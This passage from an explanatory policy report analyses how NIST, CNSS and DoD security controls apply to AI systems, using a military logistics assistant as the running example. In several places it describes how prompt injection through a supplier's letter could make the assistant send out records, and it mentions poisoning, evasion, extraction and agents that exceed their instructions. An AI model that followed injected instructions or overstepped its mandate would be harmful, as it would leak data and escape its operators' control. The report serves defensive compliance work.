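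The moderate baseline includes every control that Kressel and colleagues list for prompt injection. The command could therefore truthfully report full coverage even though a sentence in a supplier's letter could still make the assistant send out records. For evasion, the baseline has only SI-10, which lets altered pictures through. Adding AC-2(12) and AC-4(15) would help a little by flagging unusual account activity and unsanctioned information, but neither makes a classifier harder to fool.

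SAFE-AI marks 100 controls as affected by AI. Seven are only in the high baseline, and 15 are in no baseline. Another four belong to the program management family, which agencies apply across the organization rather than through baselines. The remaining 74 are in the moderate baseline, so for a system like the assistant, most of the work is reexamining controls it already has.

The selection of controls depends quite heavily on who makes it. SAFE-AI's 100 controls leave out SI-15, SI-19(6) and SA-11(2), which NIST (2026) proposed in a draft for predictive AI. The draft's list, which is admittedly incomplete, leaves out AC-23 and SI-20. One entry in SAFE-AI's table concerns Google's DocumentAI and another mentions an "IRS gatekeeper", so parts of the table probably began as work on tax forms.

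Kressel and colleagues give assessors interview questions with model answers. Under AC-6, the assessor asks what prevents a language model from having too much autonomy and what permissions its plug-ins have. Under AC-3, the assessor asks how the organization approves access to the chat function to reduce direct prompt injection. Under AU-6, the assessor asks which audit records the chat plug-in produces, and under CA-8, how often testers attack the AI platform and with what scope.

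These questions would help an assessor who has never examined a model, because they show where to look. The sample answers are less helpful because they are mostly sentences with blanks. The one for CA-8 leaves the organization to fill in the frequency and scope of testing, so it could enter "every five years" for the frequency. The interviews may show whether anyone has thought about an attack, but the assessor needs test results to find out whether the defense works.

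### Does NIST need to write new controls?

NIST's overlay project is based on the view that existing controls will mostly work for AI if specialists explain how to apply them. NIST says it will design the overlays to work "in conjunction with" an organization's existing controls. Kressel and colleagues take the same approach, partly so that assessment teams can keep using processes they know. Neither claims that the existing controls are sufficient. SAFE-AI describes some residual risk for nearly every threat, and NIST asked reviewers of its January 2026 draft whether any gaps called for new controls.

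There is a good argument for keeping the catalogue general, because controls that describe security functions in fairly abstract terms can outlast particular products. NIST has withdrawn SC-19, a control on internet telephony, as "technology-specific", and now expects agencies to treat that technology like any other. It doesn't follow this principle strictly, since it still has controls on wireless access and mobile code. A new control could also be impossible to meet or too easy to pass. Assessors would have to fail every model if the control required resistance to all adversarial inputs, but if each agency could choose the level of resistance, some would choose one that any model could pass.

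The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, is more critical of the catalogue. Its public comment to NIST on AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), identifies gaps in four families of controls: access control, identification and authentication, audit, and supply chain. It attributes the gaps to an assumption that software only carries out predefined instructions. For example, the audit controls depend on linking each logged action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create other agents. The logistics assistant could have a simpler version of this problem, because an ordinary mail log would show that its account sent a message but not that a sentence in a supplier's letter prompted it.

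FDD's recommendations are milder than its diagnosis, and none of them necessarily requires a new control. It wants NIST to update existing frameworks, not "invent a new security philosophy". For SP 800-53, it asks NIST to finish the overlays for agents sooner and to publish interim advice on compensating controls, which are substitutes for controls that an agency can't implement. It also wants tests for agents added to SP 800-53A, the companion volume of assessment procedures.

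A stronger argument for new controls is based on how assessments work. Assessors report on the controls in the security plan, so a weakness that matches no control can easily drop out of the report and then the plan of action and milestones. An agency also has to account in writing for every control in its baseline, whereas it can overlook a paragraph of guidance.

NIST could add controls quickly, and it accepts proposals for new ones at any time (NIST, 2025). The August 2025 release added a new control and two enhancements, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, and came out about three weeks after a two-week comment period ended. Victoria Pillitteri, who works on both the catalogue and the overlays, said the agency can now "develop and rapidly issue updates" (NIST, 2025). But the baselines did not change, so the three additions apply to a system only if someone tailors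 them in. The same would be true of a new control for AI unless NIST also put it in a baseline or an overlay.

The catalogue already has the controls an agency needs for provenance and threat modeling, and better selection would fix most of the problem. A new control seems most justified for robustness. Requiring the agency to measure the model's robustness would be more realistic than requiring the model to resist attacks. The agency would test the model with specified attacks, report its accuracy, and stop relying on it if accuracy fell below a stated level. An assessor could check whether the agency had done this even if nobody knew how to prevent the attacks.

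## What is in NIST's control overlays for AI, and how far have they got?

NIST is developing control overlays in which its own specialists select and explain the controls for each kind of AI system, so that a logistics command doesn't have to. On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page listed no public draft of any overlay. The project had produced only a concept paper, a twelve-page outline of one overlay, and slides.

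The overlays will also be optional. NIST calls them a starting point and tells organizations they can use as much or as little of them as they like. But once an agency writes an overlay's controls into a system's security plan, assessors check them like any other controls.

### A schedule that has slipped

The idea for the overlays came from a 2025 workshop on another NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile. Participants' feedback led NIST to plan guidelines focused on implementation, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST (2025) released the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. MeriTalk, a trade news site, quoted its reasoning that AI systems are mostly software but "introduce different security challenges and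 risks than traditional software".

NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 it issued the outline instead, as material for a second workshop. The outline describes a series of reports in which IR 8605 would explain the method and four volumes would contain the overlays: A for predictive AI, B for generative AI, C for developers and D for agents. NIST planned to release drafts of IR 8605 and volume A by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

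In May, Victoria Pillitteri gave later dates, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). She expected the draft for predictive AI that summer and the one for agents in late summer or early fall. Neither draft was on the project page in December. Pillitteri said NIST was issuing the drafts one after another to get something out quickly and learn from each, "because we realize adoption is happening now".

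The first use case also changed, from generative AI when Pillitteri and Vassilev demonstrated the method in September 2025 to predictive AI by January. Predictive AI is probably easier to start with, since a system that outputs a failure date has fewer ways to go wrong than one that writes free text.

### How NIST builds an overlay

The method has four steps. The team chooses a use case, assesses its security risks, and selects and tailors controls to manage them. It then compares those controls with the ones an organization already has, to find what is missing.

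As an example, Pillitteri and Vassilev listed eleven controls that might help against model poisoning, including AC-6 (Least Privilege), SI-7 (integrity checks) and SR-3 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes), and left the list open-ended. Ten of the eleven are in the moderate baseline, and the other, SC-32 (System Partitioning), is in no baseline. MITRE's SAFE-AI guide lists only SR-3 for the same attack. Because specialists disagree this much, a published overlay that others can criticize would help.

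For the January outline, the team planned to map each numbered attack in NIST's taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, set aside the controls that an organization should already have, and tailor the rest to the use case. In September, the team had assumed only that an organization had a security program and had chosen some controls. In January, it assumed that the system is rated moderate and has the whole moderate baseline in place. An overlay can then be short, because it covers only what AI adds. NIST said it would revisit this assumption and asked reviewers to suggest alternatives.

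NIST also assumes that an agency has the base control whenever the overlay adds only an enhancement. This assumption holds for the six enhancements in the outline that are outside the moderate baseline, because their base controls are all in it. It doesn't hold for some of the further additions NIST proposes. The base control of SA-17(3) is only in the high baseline, and those of PT-3(1), SI-19(6) and SI-19(7) are only in the privacy baseline.

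### Maintenance and recruitment

NIST chose two predictive systems as use cases, each with a model that may run on the agency's own computers or in a supplier's cloud. The first predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, opens work orders for preventive maintenance, and learns from the maintenance that the equipment needed. The second screens job applicants by predicting from their resumes who would succeed, and it learns from the results of interviews and hires.

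The systems face different attackers. In the maintenance system the data belongs to the organization, so an outsider would first need access to a sensor, a repair record or the network. The recruitment system takes files from anyone who applies, and applicants who get an interview also contribute to later training. NIST may add a control, SI-10(5), that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An agency could apply both restrictions to data from its own generators, but a recruiter could restrict only the file format, because most applicants are strangers.

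In the outline's proposed structure, each control could include separate advice for private and public data, and for models run in-house or by a supplier. The worked entries don't yet include this separate advice, and none of them distinguishes between the maintenance and recruitment systems.

### The eleven worked controls

NIST worked out eleven controls as samples of the detail it has in mind:

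| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST's added text covers | Attacks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Minimum access for people, services, models and pipelines | Model and data poisoning |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Recording models, data pipelines and machine learning libraries as part of the configuration | Targeted and model poisoning |
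| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Checking how a change affects the model's behavior | Evasion |
| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Adapting scans to machine learning software and model files | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Tracking threats to the model, its data and its tools | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
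| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | No | Benchmarks for resilience against known attacks | Evasion |
| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Applying lessons from earlier systems | Evasion |
| SC-5(3), Detection and Monitoring | No | Watching for corrupted data and uncontrolled queries | Model extraction |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Keeping model details and training data from leaking through use | Model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data |
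| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Checking inputs for system commands | Model poisoning |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Monitoring activity around the data and the model | Model extraction |

An overlay can alter a control's requirement, fill in a blank, or add to the discussion, which is the explanatory text below the requirement. NIST adds discussion to all eleven controls, fills in a blank for one (RA-5), and changes no requirements.

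That is a fairly serious limitation, because the discussion explains a control without adding requirements. Much of the new text is also tentative. Under CM-2, for example, the organization "considers" AI components to be in scope, so an agency could decide they are not and still meet the control.

NIST fills in only one blank, how often to scan under RA-5. It says to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The organization still has to set those intervals and decide which changes are significant. Under CM-4, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behavior. An agency that takes this seriously would have to judge a change by its effect on the model's answers, so it would need to test the model before deciding whether to scan. SC-7(10) also has a blank, for how often to test whether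 information can leak out. NIST says the frequency may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but it doesn't suggest a value.

The links to numbered attacks also need work. The text for SI-4(2) lists poisoning and evasion among the attacks that monitoring should identify, but the entry cites only the number for model extraction. CM-4 covers an organization's changes to its own system, yet its only link is to evasion, an outsider's attack. Someone who used these links to find defenses against evasion would find CM-4 and miss SI-4(2). None of the eleven entries cites backdoor poisoning, although NIST calls the entries illustrative and may well cover it later.

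The overlay's main contribution is its selection of controls. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that adopted the overlay would have to add them to its security plan or explain why it hadn't. The contractor that trains a maintenance model, for instance, would have to do threat modeling under SA-11(2). NIST assumes the same analysis applies to in-house developers and outside vendors, but the analysis could be hard to enforce with a commercial vendor that won't describe its training data.

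NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may add but has not yet tailored. Some, such as CA-8 (Penetration Testing) and SR-4 (Provenance), would fill gaps in the moderate baseline. Others are less obviously about AI, such as PE-9(2), which concerns automatic voltage controls for power equipment. SA-17(3) (Formal Correspondence) calls for a formal specification and evidence that the system matches it. This might be possible for a small piece of security software around a model, but nobody can write such a specification for what a large neural network has learned.

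### Least privilege, worked through

AC-6 shows what the added text can achieve. Its requirement, which NIST leaves unchanged, is that users and software processes acting for them get only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The overlay entry begins with labels showing that AC-6 is in the moderate baseline and applies continuously, from training through maintenance. The agency may handle it through the identity and access system it already uses for everything else.

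The new discussion applies the rule to services, models, AI agents and training pipelines as well as people. It suggests giving training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring agents their own identities, and restricting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. For a system that predicts generator failures, an agency might divide access like this:

| Account | What it can read | What it can change |
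|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Sensor readings | Adds readings to the data store |
| Training pipeline | Approved readings and repair records | Saves a candidate model |
| Prediction service | Current readings and the approved model | Opens work orders |
| Monitoring agent | Predictions and later repairs | Raises alerts |

An engineer, using a fifth account, would test each candidate model and approve it for use.

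Suppose an intruder takes over the prediction service. If all four programs shared one account, the intruder could rewrite the repair records used in the next round of training (data poisoning) or overwrite the approved model (model poisoning). With separate accounts, the intruder can't do either from the prediction service, but can still open false work orders. Separate accounts also make the logs more useful, because each entry points to one program.

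NIST also expects permissions to change over a system's life. A contractor who needs three years of repair records to train a model no longer needs them once the model is in service, so the agency should withdraw that access.

But the system learns from repair records, which mechanics have to be able to write. A mechanic who records repairs that never happened is using access the job requires. AC-6 can limit how many people can write the records, but the agency needs another check on what they write.

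The discussion is useful to an assessor, who might otherwise check only human users' accounts, but it doesn't give firmer grounds for failing a system. NIST writes that organizations "consider" assigning unique identities, so an agency with one shared account for all its pipelines could still fail only under the original requirement.

### What the starting point leaves out

Most agencies are probably now in more of a hurry to adopt generative assistants and agents than predictive models, but the overlays for assistants and agents come later. The logistics assistant closely resembles the generative use case. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe a language model, hosted in-house or by a third party, that searches an organization's own documents or the web and helps internal staff write summaries and analyze data. Because the assistant also sends email, the command would need parts of the agent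 overlay too. NIST says agencies can combine overlays, but in the January plan these two were the second and last of the four volumes.

The predictive overlay isn't a good substitute. An agency could reuse its advice on separate accounts and configuration records, which depends little on the type of model. But NIST's taxonomy lists prompt injection only for generative AI, so there is no reason for an overlay based on attacks against predictive AI to cover a malicious instruction in a supplier's letter.

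The 2025 taxonomy of attacks is still the latest final edition, but on 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. The overlay project's page still lists the 2025 edition as its source. The team will have to update its mappings or publish overlays tied to the older list, which is weaker on agents.

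NIST's starting assumption doesn't cover high-impact systems. An agency could still apply the overlay on top of the high baseline, which already includes some of NIST's possible additions, such as penetration testing and a separate environment for testing changes. But NIST hasn't worked out what more an AI system needs when a failure could be catastrophic, which is where an official would most want help. The problem is simpler for a low-impact system. Its baseline lacks some of the controls that NIST assumes are already in place, including SI-7 and SI-10, so the agency would have to add those first.

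### Related NIST guidance

NIST is developing the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) alongside the overlays, but it is a separate document. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the profile gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 and sample considerations.

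A chief security officer could use the Profile to set priorities across an organization. It is less useful to someone authorizing a single system, who needs controls that an assessor can check. It is also unfinished. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026 and held three working sessions on it in the spring, but in mid-November the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

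SP 800-218A is finished and is written for developers. It extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and other large general-purpose models, identifying which parts of a model are critical for security and how to protect them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes mapping its practices to SP 800-53 controls for the developer overlay. Another source for that overlay, AI 800-1, covers the misuse of powerful models and was still a draft when NIST updated the use cases in January 2026. The command could require SP 800-218A in its contract with the company that fine-tunes its model, without waiting for the mapping.

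NIST is also doing separate work on agents. On 8 January 2026 its AI center, CAISI, asked the public how to secure them and where existing security methods fall short. The comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which found gaps in four control families, responded to this request. CAISI also tests agents. It found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and it reported vulnerabilities to three American AI companies, which fixed them. If testers can compare models this way, an overlay for agents could reasonably require an agency to measure how often attackers succeed.

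A project on agent identities is closer to AC-6, because an agency can't restrict an agent's access very precisely until the agent has its own identity. NIST links this project to its Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63).

Two other publications from the fall of 2026 concern incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers voluntary advice for when agents exceed their instructions, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's general guide to incident response.

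### What commenters have asked for

Most of the comments NIST has summarized concern the Profile, but several apply equally to the overlays. Early commenters wanted auditable tracking and testing of AI, guidance on systems with several agents, and more attention to the risks of models that can use tools. Participants at the January workshop also raised the need for consistent terms and specific, risk-based guidance (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). They also worried about the Profile's stability over time. That concern is hard to reconcile with the demand for more detail, because detailed advice on agents goes out of date quickly.

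Security staff had also told NIST that few people are trained in both cybersecurity and AI, which supports the overlay project's decision to work with controls that assessors already know. But Pillitteri and Vassilev's September 2025 slides listed a "need for guidelines that can be consistently assessed", which the outline doesn't yet meet. Two assessors could read the new discussion of AC-6 and reach different conclusions about the same shared account. NIST could fix this by writing some of its suggestions into the requirements and filling in more of the blanks, without creating a new control.

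An agency doesn't have to wait for NIST, because any organization can write an overlay. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has written one for the government's most valuable systems. A defense command with several similar assistants could publish its own, starting with the six enhancements outside the moderate baseline and a requirement that every pipeline have a separate account. It would still need someone who understands attacks on language models to write the part about supplier letters.

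## Which controls apply to AI on defense and national security systems?

A defense command that writes its own AI overlay has to fit it to a different starting set of controls than NIST assumes. National security systems take their controls from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) instruction *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), better known as CNSSI 1253. CNSS adopts NIST's catalogue and Risk Management Framework, but its instruction takes precedence where it differs from NIST's documents.

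The unclassified logistics assistant would need the same controls even if the command argued that it isn't a national security system. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), a memorandum of 16 October 2023 requires every organization in the Department of Defense (DoD, which the White House now calls the Department of War) to select controls from CNSSI 1253 for all its systems. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an index of Pentagon rules, still listed CNSSI 1253 in November 2025. NIST's moderate baseline is therefore a useful comparison for the assistant, but not its starting point.

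### Three ratings instead of one

NIST uses the high water mark to pick one baseline for the whole system, while CNSS keeps separate ratings for three objectives: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assistant is rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, which makes it an M-M-L system, one of 27 possible combinations. A table shows which objectives each control serves and the levels at which the control applies. The assistant gets every control marked for moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity or low availability.

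A high water mark still applies within each objective. If the assistant holds parts catalogues rated low for confidentiality and readiness records rated moderate, its confidentiality rating is moderate. The command can't change a rating just to get a longer or shorter list of controls. It has to add or remove controls through tailoring, where the authorizing official can see the changes.

CNSS prefers separate ratings because they match controls to systems more precisely and require less tailoring, but they can leave a language model without an integrity control it may need. For example, the chatbot that summarizes sensitive reports is rated moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. NIST requires the agency to justify removing SI-7, but under CNSSI 1253 the chatbot never gets that control because it applies only at moderate or high integrity. A team rating integrity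 should therefore consider what the model could disclose if someone else controlled its output, as well as how much harm a wrong summary would do.

### What the national security baselines add

The CNSS baselines add controls to NIST's, and CNSS gives a reason for each addition. Most of the reasons come from two assumptions that NIST doesn't make: that the organization has insider threats, and that advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay in a network for a long time) are targeting these systems and may already be inside them.

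The table compares some controls relevant to attacks on models. The last column shows whether DoD's guide assigns each control to the model, its hosting infrastructure, or both.

| Control | NIST baselines that select it | CNSSI 1253 levels that select it | Assigned in DoD's guide to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12), Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage | High | All levels of confidentiality and integrity | Model |
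| SI-7(1), Integrity Checks | Moderate and high | Moderate and high integrity | Model |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Moderate and high | All levels of integrity | Both |
| SI-10(3), Predictable Behavior | None | All levels of integrity | Model |
| SI-10(6), Injection Prevention | None | All levels of integrity | Not listed |
| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | None | Moderate and high integrity | Both |
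| SI-19(6), Differential Privacy | None | None | Not listed |
| SI-20, Tainting | None | None | Model |
| SR-4, Provenance | None | All levels of all three objectives | Model |

The assistant would start with seven of these nine controls, a large improvement over the two in NIST's moderate baseline. CNSS added the extra controls for reasons unrelated to AI. It added SR-4 and SI-15 because of advanced persistent threats, AC-2(12) because of insider threats, and SI-10(6) as general good practice.

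A selected control may still not be applied to the model. SR-4 has a blank for the systems, components and data whose origins the organization will track, and SI-15 has one for the programs whose output it will check. CNSS fills in neither blank, so a command could list its servers under SR-4 and its database under SI-15 and satisfy both controls without checking where the training data came from.

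CNSS does set values for many other parameters. For AC-2, it requires organizations to review accounts at least quarterly. Under AC-2(3), they must disable expired accounts within 72 hours and idle ones after 90 days. These are minimums, and an agency may set stricter standards.

Two of the values suit a language model less well. Under SI-2, an organization has 30 days to install security updates, which may be too short to retest a new version of the model. For SI-10, CNSS asks for validation of all inputs to web, application and database servers, and of any other input that could carry an exploit meant to run code or overflow a buffer. A supplier's letter does not run code or overflow a buffer, but the assistant's inputs are probably covered anyway as inputs to one of those servers.

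### What happens to a control that nobody can meet

The most useful difference for prompt injection may be CNSSI 1253's tailoring rule, which lets an organization remove a control if the risk it addresses doesn't exist, but not because the organization can't meet it. If the organization can't meet a control and has no substitute, it must explain this in the security plan and enter the control and its risks in the plan of action and milestones.

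The assistant's baseline includes SI-10(6), which depends on separating instructions from data. A language model can't reliably do this, so on a strict reading, the command must tell the authorizing official in writing that it can't fully prevent injection. A civilian agency using the moderate baseline doesn't have to make this disclosure, because NIST doesn't select SI-10(6) for that baseline.

The rule works only if someone applies SI-10(6) to the model. An assessor who treats injection as a database problem could check that the assistant's database queries are well written, mark the control as satisfied, and leave the letters out of the report.

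### Overlays, and the missing one for AI

CNSS publishes overlays as attachments to the instruction. They cover classified information, space platforms, privacy, intelligence systems, and cross-domain solutions, which pass data between networks of different security levels. Some are essential because the baselines don't address classified information. If the command built a second assistant for a Secret network, it would add the classified overlay. If that assistant also drew on documents from the unclassified network, the command would add the cross-domain overlay too. Each overlay opens with questions that organizations use to determine whether the overlay applies. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official and the senior privacy official resolve the conflict with the system's owners.

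Overlays can also build on each other. CNSS's *Closed Isolated Network Overlay*, for example, draws on the classified overlay of May 2014. Isolating the second assistant would make it much harder to send records to an outsider. But if somebody copied a supplier's letter containing a hidden instruction onto the network, the instruction would still work and could make the assistant give a dangerous answer.

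As of early December 2026, a search of public sources found no published or announced CNSS overlay for AI. One could still exist, because CNSS keeps some overlays on a restricted website. The closest public step is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs CNSS and the White House budget office to write policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. That policy might lead to an overlay, or it might only specify who approves what.

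The instruction also predates most of this concern. Its tables mark controls that help against ATT&CK techniques, so a team can see what protection it would lose by removing a control, but they have no matching column for ATLAS.

### DoD's tailoring guide

DoD's guide partly fills this gap. The department's chief information office published it in July 2024 and issued version 2 on 14 July 2025, which added controls to consider when assessing models. The guide covers AI systems that DoD or its contractors operate. It doesn't apply to systems already in service, though DoD wants organizations to use it in their annual reviews of controls.

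DoD describes the guide's contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and leaves organizations to decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. The guide often uses "must," but usually alongside a DoD instruction that already imposes the duty. An assessor therefore can't fail the assistant only because it doesn't follow the guide. The CNSSI 1253 baseline is binding, as are the parts of the guide that the command writes into its security plan.

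The guide divides an AI system's life into phases and lists the threats and controls for each. DoD took the threats largely from ATLAS and supplemented them with interviews with its own specialists and an internal analysis of software risks. The control lists contain 15 entries for designing and acquiring a system, about 200 for developing it, about 120 for using it and 5 for monitoring it.

The guide gives each control one column for the infrastructure layer (the servers, storage and networks that host the model) and one for the model. In the list for development, physical access control (PE-3) and encryption key management (SC-12) apply to the infrastructure, developer threat modeling (SA-11(2)) applies to the model, and least privilege (AC-6) applies to both. This split is useful because the command could give one column to its cloud host and the other to the contractor that fine-tunes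 the model. The model can also inherit protection from the infrastructure, so the contractor doesn't have to repeat the host's work.

Some of the controls assigned to models go well beyond a conventional checklist. SR-4 would require the command to document where the maintenance records and the original model came from. SR-4(3), which is in no CNSS baseline, adds a check that they are genuine and unaltered. SI-7(1) calls for integrity checks on the model during development. For SI-20, the contractor might add a few invented repair records to the training data. If the assistant, or somebody else's model, later mentioned one of those repairs, the command would know that the data had leaked and might be able to trace the source of the leak.

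DoD also gives advice that NIST's general catalogue lacks. When an organization retires an AI system, it should dispose of the weights, test results and containers (packages of software that hold the model) as well as the data. Organizations should also review a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case new kinds of information call for a higher impact rating. Such a review would make sense for the assistant, which could combine harmless repair records into a summary of which units can't deploy.

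### Twenty-three threats and one paragraph

The guide is weakest on deployed systems. One table cell lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction, membership inference, denial of service and "injection attacks". The next cell addresses all of them in one paragraph, which calls for organizations to secure the operating environment with configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring.

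These measures help against some of the threats. Strong identification makes it harder for a stranger to copy the assistant by querying it thousands of times. But encryption doesn't prevent a painted truck from evading detection, and an injected instruction works even if the mechanic logged in securely. The list of about 120 controls that follows doesn't match controls to individual threats, so an assessor has to work out which ones address evasion.

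MITRE's SAFE-AI ties its controls to individual threats and covers direct and indirect prompt injection, while DoD never uses the term "prompt injection". A team could reasonably take its threats from SAFE-AI and use DoD's two columns to decide who is responsible for each control.

One problem is that the 23 entries are different kinds of things. "Full Model Access" is a level of access, "Verify Attack" is a step an attacker takes before the real attempt, and "Continue Training After Deployment" is a choice the owner makes. They make sense in a catalogue of attackers' behavior, where each has a page of explanation, but most don't have their own mitigation.

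The assignments to models are uneven too. DoD assigns models all 33 enhancements of SA-8, a control on engineering principles. One of these is Reduced Complexity, which is good advice for a security filter but hard to follow for a network with billions of weights. Another model control, IA-6, is about hiding a password as somebody types it. It makes sense for the login page in front of the assistant but not for the model, which DoD elsewhere defines as an algorithm and a data set. SI-2(5) calls for automatic updates, which may be fine for a software library, but automatically updating a model would bypass the retesting that DoD recommends after far smaller changes.

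The list for deployed systems also omits every version of SI-7 and all audit controls, although both appear in the list for development. CNSSI 1253 still requires SI-7 for the running assistant because the assistant has a moderate integrity rating. But a team that treated the guide as a complete checklist could stop checking the weights file once the assistant went into service. DoD warns against this use, calling the tables a reasonable starting point and not a full analysis.

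### Who sets the controls after NSPM-12

The authority behind CNSSI 1253 changed on 12 June 2026. CNSS had issued the instruction under a 1990 presidential directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinds that directive and a 2022 memorandum that had strengthened security rules for defense and national security systems. It also re-establishes CNSS.

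CNSS now has four members: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the White House budget office and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Each acts through a deputy or chief information officer, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, may only recommend an adviser. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with CNSS directives and standards.

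The NSA director is also the National Manager for these systems. In that role, the director advises CNSS, assesses the security of systems across the government, and has authority over cryptography. The director can also issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to act against a serious threat, for example by disconnecting a model that attackers had learned to hijack. CNSS sets most standing requirements. NSPM-12 requires CNSS to decide which of the National Manager's existing binding directives to keep and to move those into its own directives. The National Manager then withdraws the originals.

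National security systems must meet or exceed the protection in NIST's standards unless CNSS provides otherwise. CNSS may issue a "complementary standard" that adapts NIST's baselines. If CNSS has issued nothing on a subject, NIST's relevant standards apply as the minimum.

NIST's AI overlays will probably not bind national security systems as soon as they are final, because CNSS already has its own instruction on selecting controls and the overlays are optional guidance rather than standards. Even if the overlays were legally considered standards, it is unclear what minimum an optional document could set. CNSS could settle the matter by adopting an overlay or declining to.

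CNSSI 1253 may change soon. NSPM-12 gave CNSS 90 days, until 10 September 2026, to review all its policies, directives and instructions, and up to another 90 days, until about 9 December, to rescind or harmonize those it identified. The results don't appear to be public. A new edition might not automatically apply to the logistics assistant, because NSPM-12 covers only national security systems and the Pentagon's 2023 memorandum refers specifically to Revision 5 of the instruction.

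### Could NIST's overlay fit CNSSI 1253?

In its January outline, NIST assumed a moderate-impact system with the whole moderate baseline in place. CNSSI 1253 has no such category. The nearest is M-M-M, where the assumption should hold fairly well because the CNSS baselines are built on NIST's. The assumption becomes less reliable as any of the ratings falls. An M-M-L system lacks the controls that CNSS requires only for moderate availability, but that may not matter much for an AI overlay. The M-L-L chatbot lacks SI-7, and an overlay that assumed integrity checks were already in place would not add them.

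CNSS recognizes "baseline-independent" overlays, which avoid this problem. Such an overlay can be applied to any baseline, so it has to list every control the technology needs, including ones that many systems already have. An AI version would name SI-7 and SI-10 explicitly. It would be longer than NIST's and would harmlessly repeat many baseline controls, but the same document would work for all 27 combinations.

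Some of NIST's proposed additions would be unnecessary because the CNSS baselines already include them. SR-4, for example, is in every CNSS baseline. SI-3(8), which checks inputs for unauthorized commands, is in none of them, so the overlay would still have to add it. CNSS includes SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, only for high integrity. Where CNSS has set a value for a parameter that a control leaves blank, that value would override NIST's.

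CNSS could also make NIST's advice firmer. Its overlays can include control extensions, which are statements that add functions to a control or limit how an organization may carry it out. In its new text for AC-6, NIST only asks organizations to consider giving each training pipeline its own identity. CNSS could write a control extension that says "each training pipeline has its own account", and an assessor could then fail a system whose pipelines shared an account.

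The assumptions about attackers would need more thought than the lists. In its maintenance example, NIST assumes that an outsider has to break in before poisoning the data. CNSS assumes that such an attacker may already be inside and that some insiders are hostile. An overlay based on CNSS's assumptions would have to treat the repair records as possibly poisoned from the start and require checks on their content, whereas NIST's outline focuses on who can write to them.

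According to GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, expects companies that already build around NIST's framework to adapt most easily to NSPM-12. Baidwan also expects "necessary friction" where CNSS adds requirements for particular missions. For AI, a company with complete evidence for NIST's overlay would probably still have to produce more for a defense customer.

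In the meantime, CNSS publishes a template for organizations that write their own overlays. The logistics command could start with the assistant's M-M-L baseline and add SI-20 and SR-4(3) from DoD's guide. Its overlay could then state that SR-4 covers training data, SI-15 covers the assistant's outgoing mail, and SI-10(6) applies to every document the model reads.

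## What does the National Security Agency's AI guidance add?

A command that applies SR-4 to its training data has to decide what to check and how, because neither NIST's catalogue nor CNSSI 1253 specifies this. NSA has published a series of information sheets on AI that give some of the missing guidance. They are more practical than the control text, but none is binding on its own.

### The center behind the sheets

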